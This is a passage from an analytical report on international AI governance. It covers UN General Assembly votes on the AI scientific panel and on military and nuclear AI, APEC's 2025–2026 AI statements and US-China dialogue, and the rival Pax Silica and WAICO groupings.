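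Neither the United States nor China could have stopped the other's resolution. Each text had more than 97 sponsors, over half the membership, so a vote would only have shown how isolated the objector was. Both countries also wanted their own text to pass unopposed. If China had called a vote in March, the United States could have done the same in July. Neither resolution required them to change anything, so they had little reason to object.

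In an AP story carried by Fortune (2024), Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, gave a friendlier explanation. He called the resolutions complementary, described the American one as "more general", and said China was "very appreciative of the positive role" the United States had played. AP concluded that both powers were determined to be key players in shaping the technology. These explanations are compatible, since China could easily be gracious about a resolution that imposed no obligations and would pass anyway.

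### A scientific panel and an American objection

The next resolution, adopted on 26 August 2025, set the terms for two new bodies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence about AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting at which governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Spain and Costa Rica, rather than either great power, led the drafting.

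President Trump's administration let this text pass without a vote, although at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a resolution on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. Perhaps the administration did not yet think the panel was worth opposing.

In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointments to the UN's AI panel. The Secretary-General had chosen 40 nominees, including two Americans and two Chinese, from more than 2,600 candidates. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", AP (2026) reported. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent and said Washington would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

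The Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries) and China, regretted that a vote had been called, according to the United Nations.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it did so because one of the 40 experts, Andrei Neznamov, is Russian. Recorded votes don't include governments' reasons, so someone who saw only the count might attribute Ukraine's abstention to its need for American weapons and a reluctance to vote against American wishes.

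Only 121 of the 193 members took part in the vote on the panel, so 72 left no position on record, compared with 16 on a resolution about military AI two months earlier, in December. Some governments may have stayed away because they liked the panel but didn't want to annoy Washington. Turnout may also have been higher in December because delegations were voting on more than 60 disarmament texts in a single meeting. Argentina and Israel, which often vote with the United States, neither voted against nor abstained, so they either supported the panel or didn't vote.

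A week after the appointments, many of the same governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which left out both the panel and the Dialogue. India wanted the United States to sign the declaration, while the Assembly could act without American support. This is probably the clearest case in which the adoption procedure, rather than what most governments wanted, decided whether a text's content survived.

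### What the Dialogue can produce

The UN scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026. Sessions produce summaries of the discussion rather than negotiated declarations, so governments have little opportunity to veto the outcome but also make no commitments. At most, a session can directly give the panel's findings an audience and get governments to state their views.

The process has lasted long enough for governments to argue about its second session. In November 2026 Zambia complained that developing countries had no secured funding to take part in that session properly, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A meeting meant to give poorer countries a say in AI governance will struggle if they can't afford to send anyone. This could happen without any rival sabotaging the meeting, though a large contributor that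 dislikes the process could make the shortage worse.

### The votes on military AI

Resolutions on military uses of AI have always gone to a recorded vote. Each resolution starts in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members, and then goes to the full General Assembly, so it has two sets of results. The table shows the full Assembly vote unless otherwise noted.

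| Subject | Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons (First Committee) | November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Military AI in general | December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Military AI in general | December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command (First Committee) | November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
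| AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Support for the Austrian-led resolutions on autonomous weapons has been steady. The latest received 163 votes in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The resolutions on military AI in general came from the Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of the REAIM summits. The United States voted for the first one in 2024, when only Russia and North Korea voted against, but opposed the second a year later. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia as the other votes against the second resolution, with Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstaining. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United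 States objected to a "global governance regime".

Hardly any American allies joined the United States in opposing the text. Israel switched to voting against it, but Britain, France, Japan and South Korea are not listed as opposing or abstaining. Support rose by eight votes in the year the United States withdrew its own. China is not listed as opposing or abstaining either, so it didn't join Russia in voting against the text, although several governments close to Russia opposed it or abstained. The vote looks more like the United States and Russia against nearly everyone else than a contest between the United States and China.

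Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states almost certainly supported the UN resolution, since none of them voted with the United States or abstained. They therefore don't seem to avoid every disagreement with Washington over military AI, although worry about Washington might explain why they didn't sign at the A Coruña summit two months later. They may have felt safer voting with a group of 167 than signing with a few dozen. The UN text also asked for much less, since its main decision was to hold a meeting.

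The UN's disarmament office held three days of informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. The resolution also asked the office to send a factual summary to the First Committee that autumn. This follow-up is modest, but the United States and Russia, which had both voted against the resolution, could not stop it.

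### Nuclear weapons divide the allies

Mexico's resolution on nuclear command did much worse. It calls for "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. Nine governments voted against it: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Five of them have nuclear weapons, and a sixth, Israel, is widely believed to have them.

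On the same day, 49 more governments supported the text on military AI in general. Most of the difference came from abstentions, of which there were 5 on the general text and 44 on the nuclear one. Many of the abstainers were probably allies that rely on American nuclear protection. They would have found it equally awkward to vote for telling the United States how to run its arsenal or to vote against human control. This hedging may be the best evidence in the UN votes that military dependence affects what governments will support.

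Nuclear-armed states opposed Mexico's text on human control, although several of them have endorsed the principle elsewhere, as Presidents Biden and Xi did in 2024. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India's delegate told the First Committee in October 2026 that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans". But Mexico's text covers much more than that decision. It also covers command and communications systems, including the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry messages, where armed forces may well want to use AI. A government could promise that a human will decide on a launch and still not want the Assembly to supervise the software that informs that human.

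The text may also have suffered because it came from outside the group it addressed. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, lists rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as the text's main limits. The word "demands" gave the non-binding text no more force and probably lost it votes.

### Russia writes a resolution about the panel

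In November 2026 Russia proposed a resolution with a harmless title, roughly "Support for the functioning" of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reports that it affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and calls for respect for human rights. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that it opposes the monopolization of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing nations.

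The Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN's account, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. Abstentions don't count towards the majority, so 79 votes were enough, although they came from only 41% of the UN's members. The text was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

The governments that voted against the draft did so for different reasons. The United States, which had opposed the panel, said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union supports the panel, but Ireland, speaking for the bloc, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments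 to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

So the same European governments voted for the panel in February and against a text about it in November without obviously changing their minds. At least 38 governments that had voted to appoint the panel did not vote for Russia's text. Anyone who counted how often Europe votes with Washington would record this as agreement, when in fact they disagree about whether the panel should exist. (Studies of UN votes have to deal with this problem all the time.)

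Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Qatar supported Russia. Egypt and Qatar both have close security ties with the United States, and India has been seeking American chips and investment, so here too, dependence on Washington didn't lead countries to vote with it. The text's offer of access to technology was probably enough for many developing countries, since voting for it had few drawbacks. Russia could easily look generous, since its companies don't build the leading models it wants others to share. The text also excludes military uses, and Russia's UN envoy has said he sees no reason to limit those further, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

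Who wrote a resolution seems to have mattered a good deal. The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote on a text from Spain and Costa Rica, then split badly over a text that Russia presented as supporting them. In 2024 a great power could still write a resolution on AI and have its rival let it through, and Ambassador Fu Cong thanked the Americans that year. By September 2026 the American representative at the Security Council was rejecting global governance of AI, while Fu accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

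### Can a majority do anything without the leading AI states?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that the resolutions matter. The United States has most of the frontier AI companies, and it voted against the panel, the second military AI resolution and the nuclear text. Russia opposed both military texts. A resolution asking armed forces to be careful with AI has little effect if the armed forces that use it most belong to governments that voted no. Such governments remain pivotal in Underdal's sense even when they are outvoted.

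Majority support in the General Assembly was not enough to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, a month after 163 governments had supported the Assembly's resolution, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules. The convention requires consensus, and members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

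The two results aren't quite comparable, because the convention has 128 members and was deciding on a possible path to binding rules, which is more serious than a recommendation. But the difference supports both sceptics and defenders of voting. A majority can prevail in the Assembly partly because less depends on the result.

If a great power's support can disappear after one election, other governments lose less than the sceptic assumes by going ahead without it. The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. It also sponsored the first resolution on AI, then told the Assembly two years later that AI governance wasn't the UN's business.

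The panel can write its reports whether or not Washington approves, just as work on the International AI Safety Report continued through the dispute in Paris. The June exchange on military AI needed only a room and a secretariat. Governments can use the results when they buy AI systems, regulate them at home or train their own officers. But they can't use them to find out what a frontier company is training unless the company or its government cooperates, and having two Americans on the 40-member panel doesn't secure that cooperation.

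Public votes also give governments a better estimate of *p*, the chance of punishment, than missing signatures on a summit declaration do. After February 2026, every American ally knew that many others had voted against the United States and could watch whether it punished any of them.

But calling a vote can hurt the resolution as well as the power that objects to it. In 2024 the American ambassador could say that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". After Russia's text passed, Britain's delegate said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus, and any government that dislikes a divided resolution can use the same argument to ignore it. A great power that knows it will lose may therefore still want a vote, to make the text look partisan.

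The majority has the least influence over restraint in nuclear command. The 118 governments that voted for Mexico's text cannot make the United States, Russia or China keep humans in their nuclear command centres, and the most relevant promise on the subject so far came from talks between two presidents.

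## APEC's AI statements and the talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi made that promise in Lima in November 2024, when both were there for the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). APEC is a forum on trade and growth with 21 member economies, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Its texts are non-binding and pass by consensus, so they contain only what Washington and Beijing will both accept. By contrast, France could publish its AI summit declaration without the United States, and the UN General Assembly can outvote either great power.

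When Washington and Beijing can each block parts of an APEC statement, the final text can contain less than either wanted. Suppose officials propose ten paragraphs that the other 19 members accept, but Washington objects to three and Beijing to three others. Only four survive, though each government would have accepted seven. They could do better by trading clauses, as governments did at Helsinki, but only if both badly wanted something in the text, and few governments feel that way about an APEC communiqué.

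### From Port Moresby to Gyeongju

The 2018 summit in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, ended without a joint statement, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color recalled in its report on this year's meeting. This was a first for an APEC summit. The United States wanted the text to condemn unfair trade practices, a reference to China, while China wanted it to condemn protectionism and unilateralism, a reference to the United States. Papua New Guinea's prime minister, Peter O'Neill, blamed "the two big giants in the room" and issued a chair's statement instead. The dispute was over trade rather than AI, but, as at the G7's Charlevoix summit that June, leaders also lost their agreement on everything else.

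At the 2025 summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, APEC members agreed on a declaration by leaving out what they were likely to fight over. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that the declaration, unlike the previous year's, did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization. Regan (2025) reported in *China’s Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit* that President Trump had flown home before the summit began and that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, stood in for him. The United States kept its veto by sending Bessent. Its boycott of the G20 three weeks later was less effective.

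AI was an easier subject than trade. Leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, called "the first joint vision for AI in APEC history", according to Kim's *APEC Leaders Pledge Cooperation on AI*. Lee said it emphasized innovation, investment in AI infrastructure and cooperation between governments, companies and universities. The initiative opens by recognizing "AI’s potential to fundamentally reshape economies worldwide" (APEC, 2025). *APEC leaders launch AI for All vision* (Manila Bulletin, 2025) reported that the leaders' declaration also called on members to "build AI capacities at all levels" and to keep innovation human-centred, accessible and trustworthy. The United States and China both sell AI, so neither had much reason to object to helping other members buy and use it.

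Washington and Beijing did not agree on international rules for AI. At the same summit, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that would work on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards" (Xi, 2025, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*). Washington was already rejecting attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. China presented the organization as its own proposal and did not need APEC's consent to pursue it, so the two governments could disagree about it without losing APEC's AI initiative.

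### What China wanted from Shenzhen

China hosted the next summit, in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, and asked early for a strong text. In February its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told officials to work toward a "clear, substantive outcome document", according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM outlines key tasks of APEC China 2026* (2026). APEC (2026) reported that by late August China had proposed outcomes on AI, the digital economy, connectivity and a free trade area for the whole region.

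In July, a forum in Chengdu had already agreed on a statement, published by APEC (2026), that refers to AI throughout and calls for members to share good practice on security, adoption and skills. Leaders often adopt what their officials have settled earlier in the year, so China had a reasonable basis for a similar leaders' statement in November.

Relations with Washington were less helpful. Two days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). It had also signed a declaration on supply chains with its partners days earlier. Trump still came to Shenzhen, and all 21 members adopted a text.

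The text was called an "Outlook" rather than the usual "Declaration". A source told Reuters that the host chose the name, according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), and Taiwanese delegates said that members had disagreed over the change (UDN's *APEC深圳峰會閉幕 會議提出「深圳展望」*, 2026). The change made little difference, since Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) and APEC's official web page (2026) still call the document a Leaders' Declaration.

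### What the Outlook says about AI

ABC Color reported that the APEC leaders' Shenzhen Outlook addresses AI only by praising APEC's efforts to advance discussion, such as the 2025 initiative. The Chinese text in 川观新闻's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) shows that this report is nearly accurate about AI rules but omits much of what the Outlook says about using AI.

In the Outlook, leaders commend APEC's discussions of "digital and emerging technologies", including the AI Initiative. They also support responsible use of these technologies across the economy, better public services, affordable tools for small firms and further investment in infrastructure. They want reliable and affordable energy to develop the technologies, which presumably means power for data centres. In one sentence, they encourage members to deal with data breaches, online fraud and deliberate misuse. The Outlook does not mention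 model testing, systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend, or what companies should do before releasing a model.

The Chengdu statement is the best comparison, since the same 21 members were involved and China hosted both meetings.

| Subject | Chengdu forum, July 2026 | Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | AI throughout | Mostly "digital and emerging technologies" |
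| Security | "Secure development and deployment of AI", with shared good practice on infrastructure | A secure environment for innovation in general |
| Risks | Members should consider policies that address risks | Members should address data breaches, online fraud and deliberate misuse |
| Open-source models | Support for projects with strong security assurance | Nothing |
| Next step | Regular policy dialogues on AI in APEC's digital economy group | Yearly reporting on a separate statement about jobs |

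The Outlook is more specific than the Chengdu text about misuse but otherwise contains less about AI. The Chengdu text contained few requests, mostly that members share what works, so the Outlook reduces attention to AI more than it weakens any real obligation.

China did get a separate document on innovation, although its subject is employment. In the statement published by APEC (2026), leaders promise to protect workers' rights, retrain people and help small firms adopt new technology. The statement mentions AI only in the title of the 2025 initiative, but its follow-up clause is better than those in most AI declarations. APEC's working group on human resources will lead the work, and a report on progress will go into the senior officials' annual report, according to the full text in Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026). If a member does nothing, the other 20 will at least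 be able to see the gap in that report.

### AI, SI or neither

The Outlook probably uses the phrase "digital and emerging technologies" instead of "AI" because every member could agree to it. Under a 2026 executive order, the US government's official name for AI is "Super Intelligence", or SI. UDN reported that on the night before the Outlook was adopted, Taiwan's delegation said members were still arguing over concepts and terms, including "AI" and "SI".

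The different language versions support this. The Chinese version of the Outlook warns against deliberate misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", while the English version, quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, has "digital and emerging technologies" instead. Hardly any government would defend the malicious use of AI, so the objection was probably to the term "artificial intelligence" rather than to the warning. The Russian version on the Kremlin's website also seems to use the term more freely. The Russian magazine Profile describes the jobs statement as covering "artificial intelligence, digital and new technologies". Each government could present a version that suited it at home, though some of these differences may just be loose translation.

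Even the Chinese version uses "digital and emerging technologies" eleven times and "artificial intelligence" only three times, one of them in the title of the 2025 initiative. That title helped keep the term in the text. To remove it, members would have had to rename a document that leaders had already adopted, and under consensus any one of them could have refused.

The delegation also warned against treating the dispute as simply one between the United States and China. Other members had their own reasons to care. South Korea and Japan both have laws on "artificial intelligence", and their officials might reasonably have asked whether "super intelligence" covers the same systems. The delegation added that APEC negotiates to the last minute nearly every year.

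Changing the name also weakened the commitments. Drafters usually make a promise easier to keep by using a vague verb, but a vague noun has the same effect. A government that promises the responsible use of AI might have to explain what it does about AI, whereas one that promises the responsible use of digital and emerging technologies can point to its rules on online payments.

### The "important consensus"

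On 17 November, the day before the summit opened, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials, Chen Xu, said that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI. He told reporters that they had discussed its "safe deployment and responsible application" and, for the first time, the role of data. Stan (2026) pointed out in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* that Chen gave no details of what they had agreed.

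Chen's phrase closely resembles the first two headings of the Chengdu statement, on "secure development and deployment" and "responsible adoption". Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so "safe deployment" in an English report may be the "secure deployment" that members had accepted in July. Chen was probably describing a real agreement among officials, but leaders repeated only part of it, keeping "responsible" and dropping secure deployment.

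He also spoke before the negotiations were over. China had hoped to settle the leaders' text by that evening and failed. Hosting put it at a disadvantage, because a summit that ended without an agreed text would embarrass the host most, and every other member knew this. China controlled the agenda and chose the title, but it also had the strongest reason to give way on the wording. India had a similar problem in New Delhi, where it wanted the American signature.

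After the summit, Wang called the Outlook the most consequential achievement in APEC's history, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. The paper also listed AI governance among the summit's priorities, although the Outlook doesn't mention it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed directly

The two powers have gone slightly further with each other. In Lima, Biden and Xi promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting rather than a joint document.

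The Lima promise about nuclear weapons required nothing new of Washington. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. The Lima promise covers only the decision itself, not the warning systems in Mexico's UN resolution. It is narrower than the promise in the military AI text that China had declined in Seoul two months earlier, which also covered actions critical to the decision. Xi's statement was still useful, since China says very little about how it would control its nuclear forces in a crisis. But neither side can check the other, and the leaders set no date to return to the subject.

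In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. If a model built in one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use such a channel to ask quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed on the name (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). Beijing's statement a day later called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

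The disagreement over names did much less harm in the bilateral talks than in Shenzhen. Washington and Beijing can each publish their own account of the same meeting, using whichever name they like. APEC needs one English text for 21 members, so it had to find a third name or drop the sentence.

The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. Trump and Xi were both in Shenzhen that month, and The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* reported beforehand that they were expected to hold their third meeting of the year. They also met President Putin, and ABC Color named the war in Ukraine and cuts in nuclear arsenals as subjects of that meeting. None of this establishes that officials held the AI exchange, which is separate from the leaders' meetings. The precedent is discouraging, since American and Chinese officials held only one round of AI talks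 under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024.

### Do direct talks help the wider declarations?

APEC's record gives some support to the idea that leaders agree on declarations more easily when relations between Washington and Beijing are good. In 2018 the two powers were in a trade war and leaders adopted no declaration. In 2025 Trump and Xi agreed to roll back some of their trade and technology controls two days before leaders adopted the Gyeongju Declaration. In 2026 the summit again followed a round of direct talks. When relations are good, each government has less reason to spoil the other's summit. But APEC leaders also adopted a declaration in November 2020, when relations were very bad, so good relations can't be a requirement.

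The talks seem to have done nothing for the AI content of APEC's statements. The Outlook has less on AI than the Chengdu statement, which came two months before the dialogue was announced. It should have more if the talks helped the two governments to agree on AI more widely. The talks may even have made officials less willing to fight for AI language in Shenzhen, since they had another place to discuss it, though nobody involved has said so.

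On some subjects, having more governments endorse a text adds little. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would work no better if Chile and Thailand also endorsed it. But retraining workers, stopping online fraud and moving data across borders need action from most APEC members, and the Outlook and the jobs statement cover these subjects in the most detail.

This division of labour disadvantages the other 19 members. They run their hospitals and banks on American and Chinese models, but they have no seat in the dialogue and no right to be told about an incident reported through the channel. They also can't keep the talks going if one side loses interest, as the next American president might.

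APEC can help modestly with that last problem. Its summits take place every year whether or not Washington and Beijing are on good terms, and give both presidents a reason to be in the same region. Biden met Xi at the Lima summit, and Trump met him in South Korea just before the Gyeongju summit. Vietnam will host the next in 2027.

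## The US-led and Chinese-led AI groupings

Ten governments endorsed a declaration on AI supply chains days before APEC leaders adopted a text that mostly avoided naming AI. The declaration used the American name for AI throughout. All ten governments belong to Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and factories that AI depends on. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to set up China's own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi had promoted at APEC the year before. Neither power needs the other's consent for these texts. Each can also offer its partners investment, technology or training, which may give them a better reason to stay than a statement of principles does.

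### Pax Silica grows from seven signatories to 24

Pax Silica is Latin for "silicon peace". The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain signed the original declaration, which is not legally binding. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the European Union, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (June 2026) also lists India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines, Finland, Greece, Norway and Sweden as members.

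The signatories of the original declaration promised to use private industry and finance to make their supply chains more secure. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state who created the group, told reporters more bluntly that the goal was to make America "the arsenal of AI in this century", with a lead that no adversary could overcome.

China does about 80% of the world's rare-earth refining and makes about 70% of its lithium-ion batteries, Mother Jones reports. A country that builds chips or data centres with these materials has a lot to lose if Beijing restricts exports. In the earlier formula, Pax Silica should lower *L*, the loss from Chinese punishment, by giving members other suppliers. It may also raise the loss from American punishment, because members would rely more on the United States and its partners.

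### What the San Francisco Declaration protects

The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain endorsed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. In the full text, which Tulsa Today published, they agree that two things need protection.

- Sensitive technologies, including software, materials, components, know-how and the means of producing them. They count as sensitive if a hostile actor could use them to gain a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Technologies whose unauthorized transfer or misuse could seriously threaten security also count.
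- Critical infrastructure that AI supply chains run on, such as ports, transport, communications and energy networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The concern covers disruption, hostile control and leaks of the data that passes through them.

The governments call safeguarding these technologies a "shared endeavor", but the declaration does not list controlled products or set a deadline. They also reaffirm cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own export rules. A country that already restricts sales of advanced chips could therefore endorse the declaration without changing anything. The definitions could still matter later, because a government that has agreed a technology is sensitive would find it harder to explain to its partners why it sold that technology to China.

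Most of the practical work is supposed to come from five proposed working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
- adoption of AI in important sectors;
- cooperation on supply chains, from raw materials to finished systems;
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* reported that members would establish the groups. The Emirati state news agency, WAM, was more cautious in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), which described the groups as "proposed" and reported that officials discussed what they could deliver over the next six months. May 2027 would therefore be a reasonable time to check whether they have produced anything.

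### "Super Intelligence" and its footnote

The San Francisco Declaration calls AI "Super Intelligence", in line with the executive order mentioned in The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. It includes the footnote "For some participants, 'super intelligence' refers to 'artificial intelligence.'"

The ten governments agreed to protect things like chips, ports and data, but the new name could easily mislead people. In most writing on AI, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than any human. A casual reader who saw WAM refer to the "superintelligence ecosystem" or Israel National News to an "emerging era of superintelligence" might think the governments had agreed on how to handle such systems.

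Still, the footnote let partners accept the American term without adopting it at home. The United States could also keep its preferred term more easily in an opt-in text than at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen four days later, which required consensus.

### Most members did not endorse the second text

Only ten of the 24 signatories that Mother Jones counted in September endorsed the San Francisco Declaration. The ten were the seven original signatories, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Those that did not endorse it include Finland, Greece, Norway, Sweden, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and the EU.

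The 14 members that did not endorse are not necessarily leaving. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", so it may have invited only some of them. The EU may also have found it hard to speak for 27 countries about enforcing national policies on sensitive technology. The clearest sign that non-endorsers remain involved is that the Philippines is due to host the group's most ambitious project, a 4,000-acre economic zone at New Clark City, about 70 miles north of Manila.

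The Philippine zone also shows how hard it is to tell what membership brings. It lies in the Luzon Economic Corridor, a development scheme launched in 2024, before Pax Silica existed, so some of the investment might have come to the area anyway.

### The money is mostly a plan

In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. It also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the announcement was not an appropriation. The outlet could not establish how much money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

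A second plan, the Silicon Highway, would use AI and cryptographic checks to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Qualifying shipments would clear customs faster. The State Department invited applications on 12 August for up to three awards of up to $50 million each, and closed the competition eight days later. Its public listing gave the estimated total funding as zero, although the department had described a commitment of up to $50 million. By 17 November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient. There may have been one, but partners had little confirmed spending to point to when they gathered in San Francisco.

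Governments join anyway because they expect benefits. Kazakhstan's government, for example, hopes for investment, technology transfer, access to partners' markets and help processing its minerals at home instead of exporting them raw. It also signed a separate statement with the United States on data centres, computing resources and "trusted AI models".

### Who joined the Chinese organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and for a year no government formally announced that it would join, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. They may have felt safer signing together, as governments may have at the G20 in Johannesburg.

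RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) names all 29. Eight more signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Together they are:

- in Asia and the Middle East, China, Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam;
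- in Africa, Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia;
- in Latin America and the Caribbean, Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela;
- in Europe and the Caucasus, Belarus, Georgia, Russia and Serbia.

The original 29 countries and the eight added later make 37, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gives a total of 38 by November. According to The Business Times' *Waico*, the original 29 included no G7 or EU members. The eight later additions include none either.

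### A treaty with few known demands

WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO deals only with civilian uses, according to Kazakhstan's draft on the agreement, as reported in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. The organization is also meant to help members coordinate their national strategies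 and run joint research and education projects, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

Unlike the Pax Silica declarations, the WAICO agreement is almost certainly a treaty. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes it as one, and governments are handling it like one, with formalities that a political declaration doesn't normally need. China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement, through its legislature in November. The Russian government then accepted it by decree and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). China is the depositary, the government that keeps the original and records who has joined.

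It is less clear when the agreement takes effect. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. Signatories that still have to approve the agreement at home are probably not yet bound by it as members.

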